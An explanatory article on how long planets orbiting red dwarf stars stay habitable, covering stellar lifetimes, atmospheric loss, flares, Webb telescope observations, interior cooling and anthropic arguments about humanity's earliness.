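# The habitable lifetime of planets orbiting red dwarf stars

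## What a habitable lifetime is, and how a model can limit it

A red dwarf, or M dwarf, is a small, dim star with roughly 0.08 to 0.6 times the mass of the Sun. Red dwarfs are the most common stars. *The Solar Neighborhood LVI* (LeBlanc, Johns and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,352 systems with a red dwarf as the main star within 25 parsecs (about 80 light years) of the Sun, and puts red dwarfs at 75% of all stars in the neighbourhood. Red dwarfs fuse hydrogen slowly, so they shine faintly and steadily for longer than the universe's current age of 13.8 billion years. The heaviest last tens of billions of years, and the lightest last trillions.

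Many red dwarfs have a rocky planet at a distance where water could be liquid. Nobody knows how long such a planet stays habitable. It could be as long as the star shines, or a tiny fraction of that. If these planets stay habitable as long as their stars shine, nearly all the habitable time in the universe is still to come, and humanity has appeared very early. Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, calculated how early that would make us. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, proposed alien civilizations that expand across space as the explanation. Both arguments require an estimate of how long red dwarf planets stay habitable, or at least a decision about which ones to count.

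The habitable zone of a star is the range of distances at which a planet could have liquid water on its surface. Loeb and colleagues estimate where it lies by balancing the starlight that reaches a planet against the heat that a surface at about 300 kelvin radiates away:

L / (4πr²) ≈ σT⁴

Here L is the star's luminosity, r the distance, T the temperature and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The distance therefore grows as the square root of the luminosity. The lightest red dwarfs begin their steady phase at about a ten-thousandth of the Sun's luminosity (Adams and Laughlin 1997, *A Dying Universe*), so their habitable zones are about a hundred times closer in than the Sun's, at some 1.5 million kilometres, or four times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Close orbits make these planets easier to observe, which is one reason most searches for atmospheres on rocky planets have looked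 at red dwarfs (*New Constraints on the M Dwarf Cosmic Shoreline*, 2026). Close orbits also expose the planets to flares, tidal locking and the loss of their air.

### The star's lifetime and the planet's

The stellar lifetime is the time a star spends fusing hydrogen steadily. A star's fuel supply is proportional to its mass, and the rate at which it burns that fuel is proportional to its luminosity. Among the smallest stars, luminosity varies roughly as the cube of mass, so lifetime should vary as the inverse square of mass. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass should therefore last at least a hundred times as long as the Sun. *The Habitability of Planets Orbiting M-dwarf Stars* (Shields, Ballard and Johnson, 2016) gives this argument, then cites detailed calculations that put the lifetime at 12 trillion years, about a thousand times the Sun's. This is about ten times the simple estimate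 because the smallest stars can burn all their hydrogen, while a star like the Sun can burn only part of it.

Loeb and colleagues use a formula in three pieces, with m for the star's mass in units of the Sun's:

- 10 billion years × m^−2.5, for m between 0.75 and 3
- 7.6 billion years × m^−3.5, for m between 0.25 and 0.75
- 53 billion years × m^−2.1, for m between 0.08 and 0.25

The bottom piece follows detailed calculations of how small stars evolve, and the top piece is scaled to the Sun. The middle piece, which covers the heavier red dwarfs, interpolates between the other two.

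| Mass (Sun = 1) | Calculation, in billions of years | Stellar lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 1 | 10 billion years |
| 0.5 | 7.6 × 11.3 | 86 billion years |
| 0.25 | 53 × 18.4 | about 970 billion years |
| 0.1 | 53 × 126 | about 6,700 billion years |

At 0.6 solar masses, the top of the red dwarf range, the formula gives a lifetime of 45 billion years. That is more than three times the age of the universe, so no red dwarf has had time to burn out.

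Estimates of the longest stellar lifetime differ by about a factor of two. Loeb and colleagues put it near 10 trillion years, which their formula gives for a star of 0.08 solar masses. Hanson and colleagues put it near 20 trillion. They use a cruder rule, in which lifetime scales as m^−3 even for the smallest stars, and it gives 19.5 trillion years at 0.08 solar masses. Shields and colleagues quote 12 trillion years for a star of 0.1 solar masses, which is also nearly double what Loeb's formula gives. These differences matter little here because the uncertainty about the planets is far larger.

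A planet's habitable lifetime is how long it keeps conditions fit for life. It can't exceed the lifetime of the planet's star, as *Brown Dwarf Atmospheres as the Potentially Most Detectable and Abundant Sites* (2019) notes for red dwarf planets, but it can be much shorter. Tristan Cook, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, takes Earth to have been habitable for about 4.5 billion years, with about one billion left, compared with 10 billion for the Sun's lifetime.

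Part of the shortfall comes from the star. *Beyond the Drake Equation* (2023) describes how stars brighten with age, which moves the habitable zone outward. A planet in a fixed orbit can then become too hot. The "continuous habitable zone" is the range of distances that stay suitable as the star ages. *A more comprehensive habitable zone for finding life on other planets* (2018) reviews the early calculation of this zone by Kasting and colleagues, which covered stars of 0.5 to 1.5 solar masses and so missed nearly all red dwarfs. The rest comes from the planet, which can stay at the right distance for a trillion years and still lose its atmosphere or its internal heat.

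### Four ways to limit the count

A modeller who doubts that red dwarf planets stay habitable for trillions of years can include that doubt in a calculation in at least four ways, which are easy to mix up.

A mass cutoff excludes all planets around stars below a chosen mass from the count of habitable planets. Loeb and colleagues vary this cutoff. Above it, they count a planet as habitable from the birth of its star to the end of the star's steady burning, which is the most generous assumption possible. A cutoff makes physical sense if something about small stars makes their planets uninhabitable from the start.

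A lifetime limit leaves out every planet whose habitable lifetime exceeds a chosen maximum. Hanson and colleagues vary this maximum from 5 billion to 20 trillion years. With a limit of 10 billion years, a planet that would stay habitable for longer is never counted, not even for its first 10 billion years. It is hard to think of a physical process that would work this way. The limit makes most sense as a stand-in for the type of star, since the longest-lasting planets would orbit the smallest stars.

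A fixed window ends at the same age for every planet, whatever its star does. In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) defines this age as the time since the star's birth after which a planet can no longer develop observers, and suggests geology as the most likely cause. Because star formation dies away, a fixed window also limits the era in which observers can develop anywhere. In Kipping's simulation of a million stars, the last star forms about 60 billion years after the Big Bang. With a window of 10 billion years, no planet could develop observers after about 70 billion years, even though some of the stars shine for trillions.

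A fractional discount counts only some red dwarf planets, or gives each one less weight, without shortening their habitable lifetimes. It changes the result only if it differs between stars. Loeb and colleagues give every star the same chance of having an Earth-mass planet in its habitable zone, so that number cancels out of their result. Hanson and colleagues try a discount that depends on the star's mass. At its stronger setting, the weight is proportional to the cube of the mass, so a star with half the Sun's mass counts for an eighth as much as the Sun, and a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass counts for a thousandth as much.

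An invented population of ten stars, all born at the same moment and each with one planet in the habitable zone, shows how much these rules differ. Two are copies of the Sun, and for simplicity their planets stay habitable for the full 10 billion years. Three have half the Sun's mass and planets that last 86 billion years. The other five have a tenth of the Sun's mass. Four of their planets last 6,700 billion years, and the fifth loses its air after 5 billion. The last column of the table gives the share of all habitable time that has passed when the planets are 4.5 billion years old, about Earth's current age.

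| Rule | Planets counted | Habitable time (billion years) | Share around Sun-like stars | Share before age 4.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 27,083 | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| Mass cutoff at 0.25 solar masses | 5 | 278 | 7% | 8% |
| Lifetime limit of 50 billion years | 3 | 25 | 80% | 54% |
| Fixed window of 10 billion years | 10 | 95 | 21% | 47% |
| One in ten red dwarf planets | 2.8 | 2,726 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

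The mass cutoff and the lifetime limit give different results partly because of the thresholds chosen. A higher cutoff would have removed the half-mass stars too. But the methods also differ in substance, since the cutoff drops the planet that lost its air because its star is small, while the lifetime limit keeps it because it was habitable only briefly. Hanson and colleagues, however, derive planet lifetimes from star lifetimes, so their model can't include a planet with a short habitable lifetime around a long-lived star. In the Center on Long-Term Risk report, which uses the same kind of limit, Cook acknowledges this omission and suggests splitting the limit into two parameters, one for whether planets of long-lived stars are habitable and one for how long they stay habitable. Cook expects this to change the results little.

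The fixed window and the lifetime limit both exclude habitable time in the distant future, so under either rule an Earth-aged planet sits near the middle of the timeline. But the window still includes red dwarf planets while they are young, and there are so many of them that most of the habitable time is still around red dwarfs. A fixed window can therefore explain why we live when we do, but not why we orbit a star like the Sun. Kipping found the same thing with realistic star populations. A window alone accounted for our date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and our Sun-like star about 33 times less well than a mass cutoff alone did.

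The one-in-ten discount has little effect because a tenfold cut in the number of planets is small compared with lifetimes 670 times longer than the Sun's. Raising the last two columns to 25% and 14% takes something as severe as the cube-of-mass weighting.

### What "early" means

The claim that humanity is early rests on comparing our date with all the dates, past and future, at which a model predicts that observers or civilizations will appear. Hanson and colleagues express the result as a percentile rank, where 1% means that 99% of advanced life arrives after us. The last column of the table above is such a rank if observers appear in proportion to habitable time. Humanity is late by another standard, since star formation peaked billions of years before the Sun formed.

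The choice of what to count also matters. Loeb and colleagues count planets with life and give no extra weight to those with larger populations. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) that individuals should be counted instead. On their view, our orbiting a Sun-like star might show only that such stars produce more individuals, and tell us little about where civilizations arise.

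To conclude that a model is probably wrong because it puts us in the first 0.2%, we must also assume that we should expect to be fairly typical of some group of observers. Without that assumption, a low rank is no argument against the model, since somebody has to come first. Loeb and colleagues say of their own result that "rare events do happen". Kipping states the assumption openly and leaves it to others to decide who belongs to the group.

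Some astronomers reject the premise that we are typical when it is applied to time. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, point out that being typical in space has a clear meaning because the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales, so one can average over it. Being typical in time has no similarly clear meaning, because the universe changes, its future may be infinite, and many quantities fall towards zero when averaged over an endless future. They allow that restricting the context, for instance to the lifetime of the Sun, can make typicality more definite. The earliness arguments do this by ranking us among a finite set of observers rather than among all moments of time. That answers much of the objection, but it makes the result depend heavily on which set is chosen.

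There are two standard rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in a chosen reference class. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few* credits this rule to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer should give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in the same situation exist.

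The two rules can lead to different conclusions about red dwarfs. Suppose that, among the ten stars, either every planet produces observers in proportion to its habitable time, or only planets of stars above the mass cutoff do. Under SSA, the probability of finding oneself at a Sun-like star is 0.07% on the first hypothesis and 7% on the second, so the observation favours the cutoff by about a hundred to one. Under SIA it favours neither, because both hypotheses contain the same two Sun-like stars and so the same number of observers in our position. The trillions of years of red dwarf life elsewhere make no difference. In Cook's model, too, the number of civilizations placed like ours does not depend on the longest habitable lifetime, at least until expanding civilizations start to prevent others from arising.

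Each rule has a well-known drawback. SIA favours heavily populated universes almost regardless of other evidence. SSA depends on the reference class: among observers at Sun-like stars, as Cook notes, humanity's date is not especially unusual. Brewer and colleagues think this second problem is less serious than it looks. They show that conclusions about proportions still hold when the reference class changes, provided the class is large enough for the question. A class of only observers at Sun-like stars is too small for a question about red dwarfs, because it leaves out any observers there. Their own rule, which behaves much like SSA here, counts against hypotheses in which red dwarfs host the large majority of observers. It still allows red dwarfs to host about as many observers as Sun-like stars do, with most of the red dwarf observers living far in the future.

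## Estimating the lifetime from physics and observation

Hazards that shorten every planet's habitable lifetime affect the total very differently from hazards that ruin some planets early and leave the rest unharmed. Suppose 99 in 100 red dwarf planets lose their air within a billion years and the last one keeps it for 5 trillion. The average habitable lifetime is still about 50 billion years, five times the Sun's lifetime. If instead every planet becomes uninhabitable at 10 billion years, none are left in the far future. So for each hazard below, it matters whether planets that survive the early years are then safe.

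### Early water loss

A newborn star dims as it contracts. This took the Sun a few tens of millions of years, but it takes a small red dwarf hundreds of millions. Segura, Güdel and colleagues (2026) report in *Stellar impact on exoplanetary atmospheric evolution and habitability* that the habitable zone of a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass moves about six times closer to the star between the ages of one million and one billion years. Light weakens with the square of distance, so a planet that ends up in the zone starts with about 36 times the light it will get later. When the star is 100 million years old, the planet still gets more than twice as much light as it will later.

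Under that much light the oceans evaporate, and the vapour traps heat, which evaporates more water. Ultraviolet light splits the vapour high in the atmosphere and the hydrogen escapes. In simulations by Johnstone (2020), which Segura and colleagues review, an Earth-mass planet with a steam atmosphere at Earth's distance from the young Sun loses between 1 and 40 Earth oceans in a few hundred million years, depending on how fast the Sun was spinning. Planets of red dwarfs should lose more water because the dangerous period lasts longer.

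This hazard lowers the fraction of planets that are ever habitable. It ends once the star stabilizes, and a planet that began with plenty of water, or that later releases water stored in its interior, can be habitable after that.

### How starlight strips an atmosphere

X-ray and extreme ultraviolet light, together called XUV, heats the top of an atmosphere until gas flows off into space. The usual estimate of the loss is the "energy-limited" formula, which assumes that a fixed share of the absorbed energy goes into lifting gas out of the planet's gravity:

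Ṁ = η × πR²F ÷ (GM/R)

Here Ṁ is the mass lost per second, η the efficiency, F the XUV flux, G the gravitational constant, and M and R the planet's mass and radius. The planet receives power πR²F, and each gram needs energy GM/R to escape. *Mapping the Landscape of M Dwarf X-ray Flares* (Dickstein, Soumagnac and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for the star's tides, which changes the answer by about 5%.

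For an Earth twin receiving 100 erg per square centimetre per second, at 10% efficiency:

- The planet absorbs 1.28 × 10²⁰ erg per second, of which 1.28 × 10¹⁹ goes into escape.
- Each gram needs 6.26 × 10¹¹ erg, so the planet loses 2.0 × 10⁷ grams (20 tonnes) per second.
- Earth's atmosphere weighs about 5 × 10²¹ grams, so it lasts 2.5 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 8 million years.

A young red dwarf emits nearly a thousandth of its light as X-rays. A planet that receives as much light as Earth does would therefore get an X-ray flux of about 1,200 erg per square centimetre per second, so a flux of 100 is not extreme.

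But the formula can't be right for Earth. Pass, Charbonneau and Vanderburg (2025), in *The Receding Cosmic Shoreline of Mid-to-Late M Dwarfs*, put Earth's total dose so far at 2 × 10¹⁸ erg per square centimetre. At 10% efficiency, that should have removed about 80 times the mass of today's atmosphere. The main problem is that the formula assumes a fixed efficiency, when a gas that cools well radiates most of the energy away before it can drive escape. Carbon dioxide cools much better than nitrogen. According to modelling that Segura and colleagues describe, Earth's atmosphere had to be at least 40% carbon dioxide to survive the Sun's XUV 3.8 billion years ago, but less than 1% was enough by 2.5 billion years ago.

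For gases that cool poorly, the simple version of the formula can instead underestimate the loss, because it leaves out that a hot atmosphere swells and absorbs more light. According to the same review, Earth's present nitrogen and oxygen atmosphere would disappear within 100,000 years at an X-ray flux of only 35.

Volcanoes can replace some of the escaping gas. Earth's atmosphere gains about 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide per second, half the loss in the example. Van Looveren and colleagues (2025) counted an atmosphere as lost when it was losing more than about 16 tonnes per second. They chose assumptions that favour survival, such as a slowly spinning star and air that is almost pure carbon dioxide. Even so, an Earth-mass planet in the habitable zone could hold its air only after about a billion years around a star of 0.4 solar masses, and only after 7 to 9 billion years around one of 0.1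 solar masses. A planet with enough gas left inside could then build a new atmosphere, so XUV may only delay habitability on some planets while preventing it on others.

### Is a planet safe once its star is quiet?

Much of the damage to a planet's atmosphere happens while its star is young, but an old, quiet red dwarf may also strip an atmosphere away. In *Atmospheric Escape Rates from Mars*, Brain, Cohen and colleagues (2026) modelled Mars in orbit around Barnard's Star, a quiet red dwarf of 0.16 solar masses that is 7 to 12 billion years old. They placed the planet where it would receive as much light as Mars does now, and left out flares. The top of its atmosphere reached about 4,000 kelvin, compared with 180 to 260 kelvin on the real Mars, partly because ultraviolet light broke up the carbon dioxide that would have cooled it. They conclude that such a planet would lose any substantial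 atmosphere within tens of millions of years.

One of their supporting calculations looks wrong. They estimate an enormous outflow of oxygen and check it against the energy-limited formula, using an XUV flux of 5 watts per square metre. That is nearly 1% of all the light reaching the planet, and about nine times the X-ray share that Pass and colleagues give for young, active stars. The conclusion doesn't depend on this calculation. By the paper's own figures, the atmosphere loses about 1,900 kilograms per second as atoms evaporate one at a time. At that rate, Mars would lose an atmosphere with Earth's surface pressure in about 70 million years.

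Mars has only a tenth of Earth's mass, so this is weak evidence about Earth-sized planets. It does show that for small planets the danger from escape can continue after the star's youth, in which case escape also limits how long they stay habitable. Even slow escape matters over trillions of years. Mars now loses about 5 × 10²⁴ ions per second, or about 130 grams per second if they are all oxygen atoms. At that rate, an atmosphere as heavy as Earth's would last about 1.2 trillion years without resupply, while the smallest stars shine for several times that long.

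### The cosmic shoreline

Since detailed models need facts that nobody has for most planets, astronomers often use a simpler test. Zahnle and Catling (2017) compared the total XUV a body has received with its escape velocity, and found that a line separates the worlds of the solar system that have atmospheres from those that don't. They called it the cosmic shoreline. With the dose I in units of Earth's and the escape velocity v in kilometres per second, a planet should keep its air if

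I < 0.00069 × v⁴

The line is drawn to pass through Mars. Earth, with an escape velocity of 11.2 km/s, could have taken about 11 times its actual dose before reaching the line.

For red dwarfs, the radiation dose is the hard part to estimate. In the standard estimate, their X-rays fade steadily after the first 600 million years. Pass and colleagues argue that this is wrong for stars below about 0.35 solar masses. Most of these stars rotate in either about a day or about 100 days, with very few in between. They must therefore spin fast and stay active for a long time, then slow down abruptly, when their X-rays drop about a hundredfold. Including this long active phase doubles the average dose. Adding the star's bright youth and its flares brings the dose to 3.1 times the standard estimate.

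The table applies their figures to a planet that gets as much light as Earth.

| Star's mass (Sun = 1) | Active phase (billion years) | Orbit (Earth's = 1) | XUV dose (Earth's = 1) | Escape velocity needed (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.029 | 130 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.073 | 77 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 38 | 15 |

An Earth twin fails at all three stars, and only a considerably heavier rocky planet passes, but this result depends on the line's position. *An empirical determination of the Cosmic Shoreline* (Meni-Gallardo and Pallé, 2026) redrew the line through Mars and four planets outside the solar system that may have atmospheres. The new line is steeper and would let an Earth twin keep its atmosphere at about 50 times Earth's dose. The Earth twin would then pass at the star of 0.3 solar masses but still fail at the other two. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number,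 because all four planets are larger than Earth and the evidence for their atmospheres is tentative.

The transition between planets that keep their atmospheres and those that lose them may not be sharp. Ji and colleagues (2025) found a broad one, because planets that start with more gas can lose more and still have an atmosphere. By their calculations, dozens more known planets could have atmospheres. Still, at a given level of starlight, planets around smaller stars receive a larger dose of high-energy radiation, which is the best physical argument for something like a cutoff in stellar mass.

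### Flares

Flares are sudden releases of magnetic energy that can outshine the star's steady XUV for minutes or hours. In *Why M-dwarf flares have limited impact on sub-Neptunes' atmospheric evaporation*, Caldiroli, Haardt and colleagues (2025) simulated flares of many sizes and added up their effects over a billion years of high stellar activity and four billion quieter years. Flares increased the total atmospheric loss by less than a factor of two. The simulated planet had five times Earth's mass and a hydrogen and helium atmosphere, so the result may not apply to Earth-like air.

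Other studies seem to find more damage. Work by do Amaral and colleagues (2022), cited by Caldiroli and colleagues, found that flares doubled the water loss from Earth-like planets over their first billion years. The most severe estimate comes from Dickstein and colleagues, who combined 11 newly discovered X-ray flares with 122 earlier ones and calculated that flares would strip an Earth-like planet of its atmosphere in 0.5 to 30 million years. But more than a third of the earlier flares came from one very active young star, AU Microscopii, and the calculation used an escape efficiency suited to a hydrogen-rich atmosphere. Dickstein and colleagues advise caution about the numbers.

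These results conflict less than they appear to. By the same energy-limited formula, a young red dwarf's steady X-rays would remove Earth's atmosphere in under a million years even without flares. Flares make this early loss somewhat worse. On the original shoreline, doubling the dose raises the escape velocity a planet needs to keep its atmosphere by only 19%.

Flares can also harm life without removing a planet's air. Szabó, Ivanov and Švanda (2025), in *ESO Expanding Horizons White Paper*, cite a model in which flares of 10³⁴ erg, striking at least once a month, destroy over 99.99% of a planet's ozone. They also cite an estimate that flares this strong occur about once every six and a half years. However, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flare-driven habitability*, argue that flares could supply the ultraviolet light needed to make the ingredients of RNA, which quiet red dwarfs may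 not provide. If they're right, life might have to start while the star is still active, when air is hardest to keep. Either way, flares mainly affect the fraction of planets that become habitable, because flares weaken as the star ages.

### What the Webb telescope has found

The James Webb Space Telescope tests for an atmosphere mostly by measuring a planet's temperature. A planet close to a red dwarf should keep one side facing the star. An atmosphere carries heat from that side to the other, so a day side as hot as bare dark rock suggests there is little or no air. Webb measures the day side's heat from the drop in infrared light when the planet passes behind its star.

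The doses below come from Pass and colleagues, and the limits from the original shoreline.

| Planet | XUV dose (Earth's = 1) | Most it could take | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAPPIST-1 b | 910 | 19 | Essentially airless |
| TRAPPIST-1 c | 490 | 17 | No thick carbon dioxide atmosphere |
| TRAPPIST-1 d | 250 | 3 | At most a few hundredths of a bar, for many gases |
| TRAPPIST-1 e | 140 | 7 | Undecided |
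| GJ 3929 b | 460 | 17 | Probably bare rock |
| LHS 1140 b | 43 | 225 | Weak hint of a nitrogen-rich atmosphere |

GJ 3929 b was the first target of Rocky Worlds, a programme that gives 500 hours of Webb time to the search for atmospheres on rocky planets orbiting red dwarfs. In *The JWST Rocky Worlds DDT Program reveals GJ 3929b to likely be…*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a dayside temperature of 782 ± 79 kelvin. A bare black rock could reach at most 737 kelvin. They ruled out a carbon dioxide-rich atmosphere thicker than a tenth of a bar.

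In *JWST-TST DREAMS*, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) analysed starlight passing the edge of TRAPPIST-1 e, which is in the habitable zone. They ruled out a hydrogen-rich atmosphere, but spots on the star blurred the signal too much to tell a heavier atmosphere from no atmosphere. Segura and colleagues put the hint of an atmosphere on LHS 1140 b at about two standard deviations, and bright patches on its star could likewise imitate the signal. LHS 1140 b is much larger than Earth and may be up to a fifth water, so we would learn little about Earth twins from even a firm detection.

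The bare planets are less informative than their number suggests. They received doses far above either shoreline, so nearly every theory predicted that they would be bare. They show that stripping happens and that volcanoes don't always replace the lost air, but not that a cooler or heavier planet of the same star has lost its atmosphere. The Rocky Worlds programme has since added LHS 1140 b and other planets that Meni-Gallardo and Pallé expect to have kept atmospheres, and finding any of those bare would be much more informative.

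Telescopes cannot directly test the longest lifetimes. Finding an atmosphere on a planet 8 billion years old would show that the atmosphere survived the star's youth, but not whether it will last another trillion years.

### Tidal locking

A star's gravity slows the spin of a close planet until one side always faces the star. The other side gets no sunlight, and researchers once worried that the air there would freeze. As gas turned to ice, more would flow in to replace it, until the planet had almost no atmosphere left.

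Climate models suggest that tidally locked planets can avoid atmospheric collapse. *Simulations of the Atmospheres of Synchronously Rotating Terrestrial Planets Orbiting M Dwarfs* (Joshi, Haberle and Reynolds, 1997) found that about a tenth of a bar of carbon dioxide could carry enough heat to the night side to prevent it. Tidal locking may even help planets near the hot edge of the habitable zone. *Stabilizing Cloud Feedback Dramatically Expands the Habitable Zone of Tidally Locked Planets* (Yang, Cowan and Abbot, 2013) found that thick clouds form where the star is overhead and reflect much of its light. In that study's model, planets stayed habitable at about twice the starlight that simpler models allowed.

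Water could still end up as ice on the night side. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Water Trapping on Tidally Locked Terrestrial Planets Requires Special Conditions*, found that winds and ocean currents normally prevent this. A planet lost all its liquid water this way only if it had large continents, about a tenth of Earth's water and less internal heat than Earth.

Tidal locking usually happens early and then persists, so by itself it affects which planets are habitable but not how long they stay habitable. It does make them more vulnerable to atmospheric loss. If a locked planet's atmosphere slowly thins, it can collapse and freeze out on the night side long before all the gas would have escaped.

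### Interior cooling

Heat left from formation and heat from radioactive decay keep a planet's interior hot, but both decline over time. This heat drives the volcanoes that replace escaping gas and return the carbon dioxide that reactions with rock remove from the air. Estimates of how long an Earth-like planet stays geologically active range from about 5 to 10 billion years.

Simulations and extrapolations from Earth's rock record both support that range. *A Window for Plate Tectonics in Terrestrial Planet Evolution?* (O'Neill et al., 2016) simulated a mantle whose heat sources fade. The simulated planets could begin with a single rigid shell, pass through a period of moving plates and return to a rigid shell once the mantle had cooled. *Extrapolations of Secular Trends in Magmatic Intensity and Mantle Cooling* (Cheng, 2018) extended trends in Earth's rock record forward and concluded that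 plate tectonics would stop in roughly 1.5 billion years, when Earth is about 6 billion years old. The simulations depend on poorly known properties of rock, and the extrapolation uses data from only one planet.

Volcanoes can also keep erupting after plate tectonics ends. Segura and colleagues cite models in which planets with a single rigid shell release about 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide per second, more than Earth does now. They say that a tenth of a tonne per second should be common even after several billion years. A heavier planet cools more slowly, and one with more thorium, whose half-life is 14 billion years, stays warm for longer. Tides can add heat if neighbouring planets keep the orbit slightly stretched, as Jupiter's other moons do for volcanic Io. But too much tidal heating can boil the oceans away.

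Of all these hazards, the cooling of a planet's interior most clearly limits how long the planet can stay habitable. Every planet eventually cools, and the timing depends mostly on the planet rather than the star, so cooling resembles a fixed time limit. But nobody has shown that this limit must come at 10 billion years rather than 30 or 100, or that every habitable planet needs active geology.

The decline of volcanic activity could still be decisive for planets around the smallest stars. If an Earth-mass planet orbiting a star of 0.1 solar masses can't hold an atmosphere until it is 7 to 9 billion years old, its volcanoes may be becoming inactive just as the planet becomes able to keep the gases they release.

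## Applying a mass cutoff: Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016)

Loeb and colleagues asked at what point in cosmic history life is most likely to exist. They followed a fixed amount of matter from the first stars to the last. For each moment t, they added up all the stars that had formed by then and were still shining, and counted the planets with life around them:

dP/dt = (1/N) ∫ dt′ ∫ dm ρ̇(t′) × ξ(m) × η × p × g(t − t′, m)

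The first integral runs over the times t′ at which stars form, and the second over their masses m. The terms are:

- ρ̇(t′), the rate of star formation. It peaked more than 10 billion years ago and fades as galaxies use up their gas. Whether it fades over 20 billion years or 50 billion makes almost no difference to the result.
- ξ(m), the share of new stars that have each mass. Most are small.
- η, the chance that a star has an Earth-mass planet in its habitable zone.
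- p, the chance that such a planet has life.
- g, the window, which equals 1 while a planet is habitable and 0 otherwise.
- N, a constant that makes the probabilities over all time add up to 1.

Loeb and colleagues use the same η and the same p for every star, so both cancel when they divide by N. The curve is the same whether half of all habitable planets have life or one in a trillion does, so it can be used to compare different times but not to estimate how common life is.

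Using the same η for Sun-like stars and red dwarfs is a simplification. The paper cites estimates of about 6% for Sun-like stars and 24% for red dwarfs, but ignores the difference because the uncertainties are large. Using these estimates would nearly quadruple the weight of red dwarfs.

The length of the habitable window matters far more. Loeb, Batista and Sloan assume that a planet stays habitable for its star's whole lifetime, never losing its air or internal heat. A planet that stays habitable for 10 trillion years therefore counts a thousand times as much as one that does so for 10 billion.

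### Why the peak moves

If only stars close to the Sun's mass can have planets with life, the probability of life peaks at about the present. If stars down to a quarter of the Sun's mass can too, the peak comes about a hundred times later. With every star included, the peak is near 10 trillion years, and only about 0.1% of the total probability falls before today.

These shifts follow the lifetime of the smallest star the cutoff allows, which rises from 10 billion years at one solar mass to 6,700 billion at a tenth of a solar mass. Small stars are also more common, but their longer lifetimes account for most of the effect.

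The position of the peak depends partly on the scale of the time axis. Loeb and colleagues plot the probability for equal steps in the logarithm of time, so the step from 1 to 10 trillion years is as wide as the step from 1 to 10 billion but contains a thousand times as many years. The number of habitable planets at any moment is highest within the first few hundred billion years and then slowly falls. The 0.1% figure is a share of the total, so it doesn't depend on the scale.

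The distribution of stellar masses also seems to contain a mistake. As printed, the formula makes more than 99% of stars red dwarfs, when the real share is about three quarters. It probably uses a natural logarithm where the astronomer Gilles Chabrier's original formula used base-10 logarithms. Correcting this roughly halves the average stellar lifetime, which would raise the 0.1% to about 0.2% but not change the conclusion.

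The peak in the far future depends on how long planets are assumed to stay habitable. If every planet stops being habitable at an age of 10 billion years and the rest of the equation is unchanged, a planet of the smallest red dwarf contributes no more than a planet of the Sun. Even without a mass cutoff, the peak then moves to about 12 billion years after the Big Bang, nearly 2 billion years ago. Between 40% and 70% of all habitable time is already past, depending on how fast star formation fades.

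Loeb and colleagues call their assumptions conservative and expect better models to make our date look even more unusual. For example, life might take a long time to start and populations might grow as a planet ages, both of which would favour later dates. But the open window already favours late dates as strongly as any window could, and a more realistic one could weaken that preference enough to outweigh every refinement they list.

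The same problem affects a test they propose. They say that finding life around Proxima Centauri, a red dwarf of 0.12 solar masses, would put our date at the 0.1% level. Such a discovery would rule out a mass cutoff above 0.12 solar masses, but it would not show that life there can last for trillions of years.

In *Is Life Most Likely Around Sun-like Stars?*, Lingam and Loeb (2017) tried to derive a mass cutoff from physics. They estimated how long the stellar wind, a stream of charged particles from the star, takes to strip the atmosphere from a weakly magnetized Earth-like planet. They compared this with the time life needs to begin, assuming that ultraviolet light drives the necessary chemistry and that small stars supply less of this light.

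| Star's mass (Sun = 1) | Time to lose the atmosphere | Time for life to begin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 million years | 200 billion years |
| 0.3 | 3.2 billion years | 7.4 billion years |
| 0.6 | 88 billion years | 0.9 billion years |
| 1 | 1,000 billion years | 0.2 billion years |

Lingam and Loeb estimate that planets orbiting stars below about 0.3 solar masses lose their atmospheres before life can start. For complex life they choose a higher cutoff of about 0.5 solar masses, which raises the 0.1% figure to about 10%. They describe these as order-of-magnitude estimates. Their times for life to begin also assume a theory of life's origin in which the rate depends on starlight, which would not apply if life began at hydrothermal vents on the sea floor.

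### Arguing backwards from our own star

We can also run the calculation in reverse, by assuming that we are typical observers and treating our position as evidence about red dwarfs. Loeb and colleagues briefly argue that if life near the Sun is typical, low-mass stars must be hazardous to life.

*Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf, 2017) applies the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to the question in its title, weighting each type of star by its abundance and the width of its habitable zone. Red dwarfs are 11 times as common as G stars like the Sun, but their habitable zones are about a sixth as wide. This weighting puts about half of today's observers around red dwarfs and 29% around G stars, so our star is unremarkable among those shining now.

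Over all time, however, Loeb, Batista and Sloan find that our star is disfavoured by about 160 to 1, because they give red dwarfs lifetimes of up to 10 trillion years. They call this a slight anomaly, comparable to having red hair. The ratio compares one red dwarf with one G star. Red dwarfs are also more common, and including this raises the odds to about 1,800 to 1 by the paper's own figures. That is probably too high, because most red dwarfs don't last 10 trillion years.

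The comparison with red hair is also imperfect because a rare event is evidence against a hypothesis only if a rival hypothesis makes the event more probable. No rival theory explains why a particular person has red hair, but our yellow Sun would be much less surprising if red dwarfs had no observers.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues offer another solution, using a reference class of anyone who could understand modern scholarship if taught it. If observers in the far future think so differently that they fall outside this class, only the present-day comparison remains, and under that comparison we are typical.

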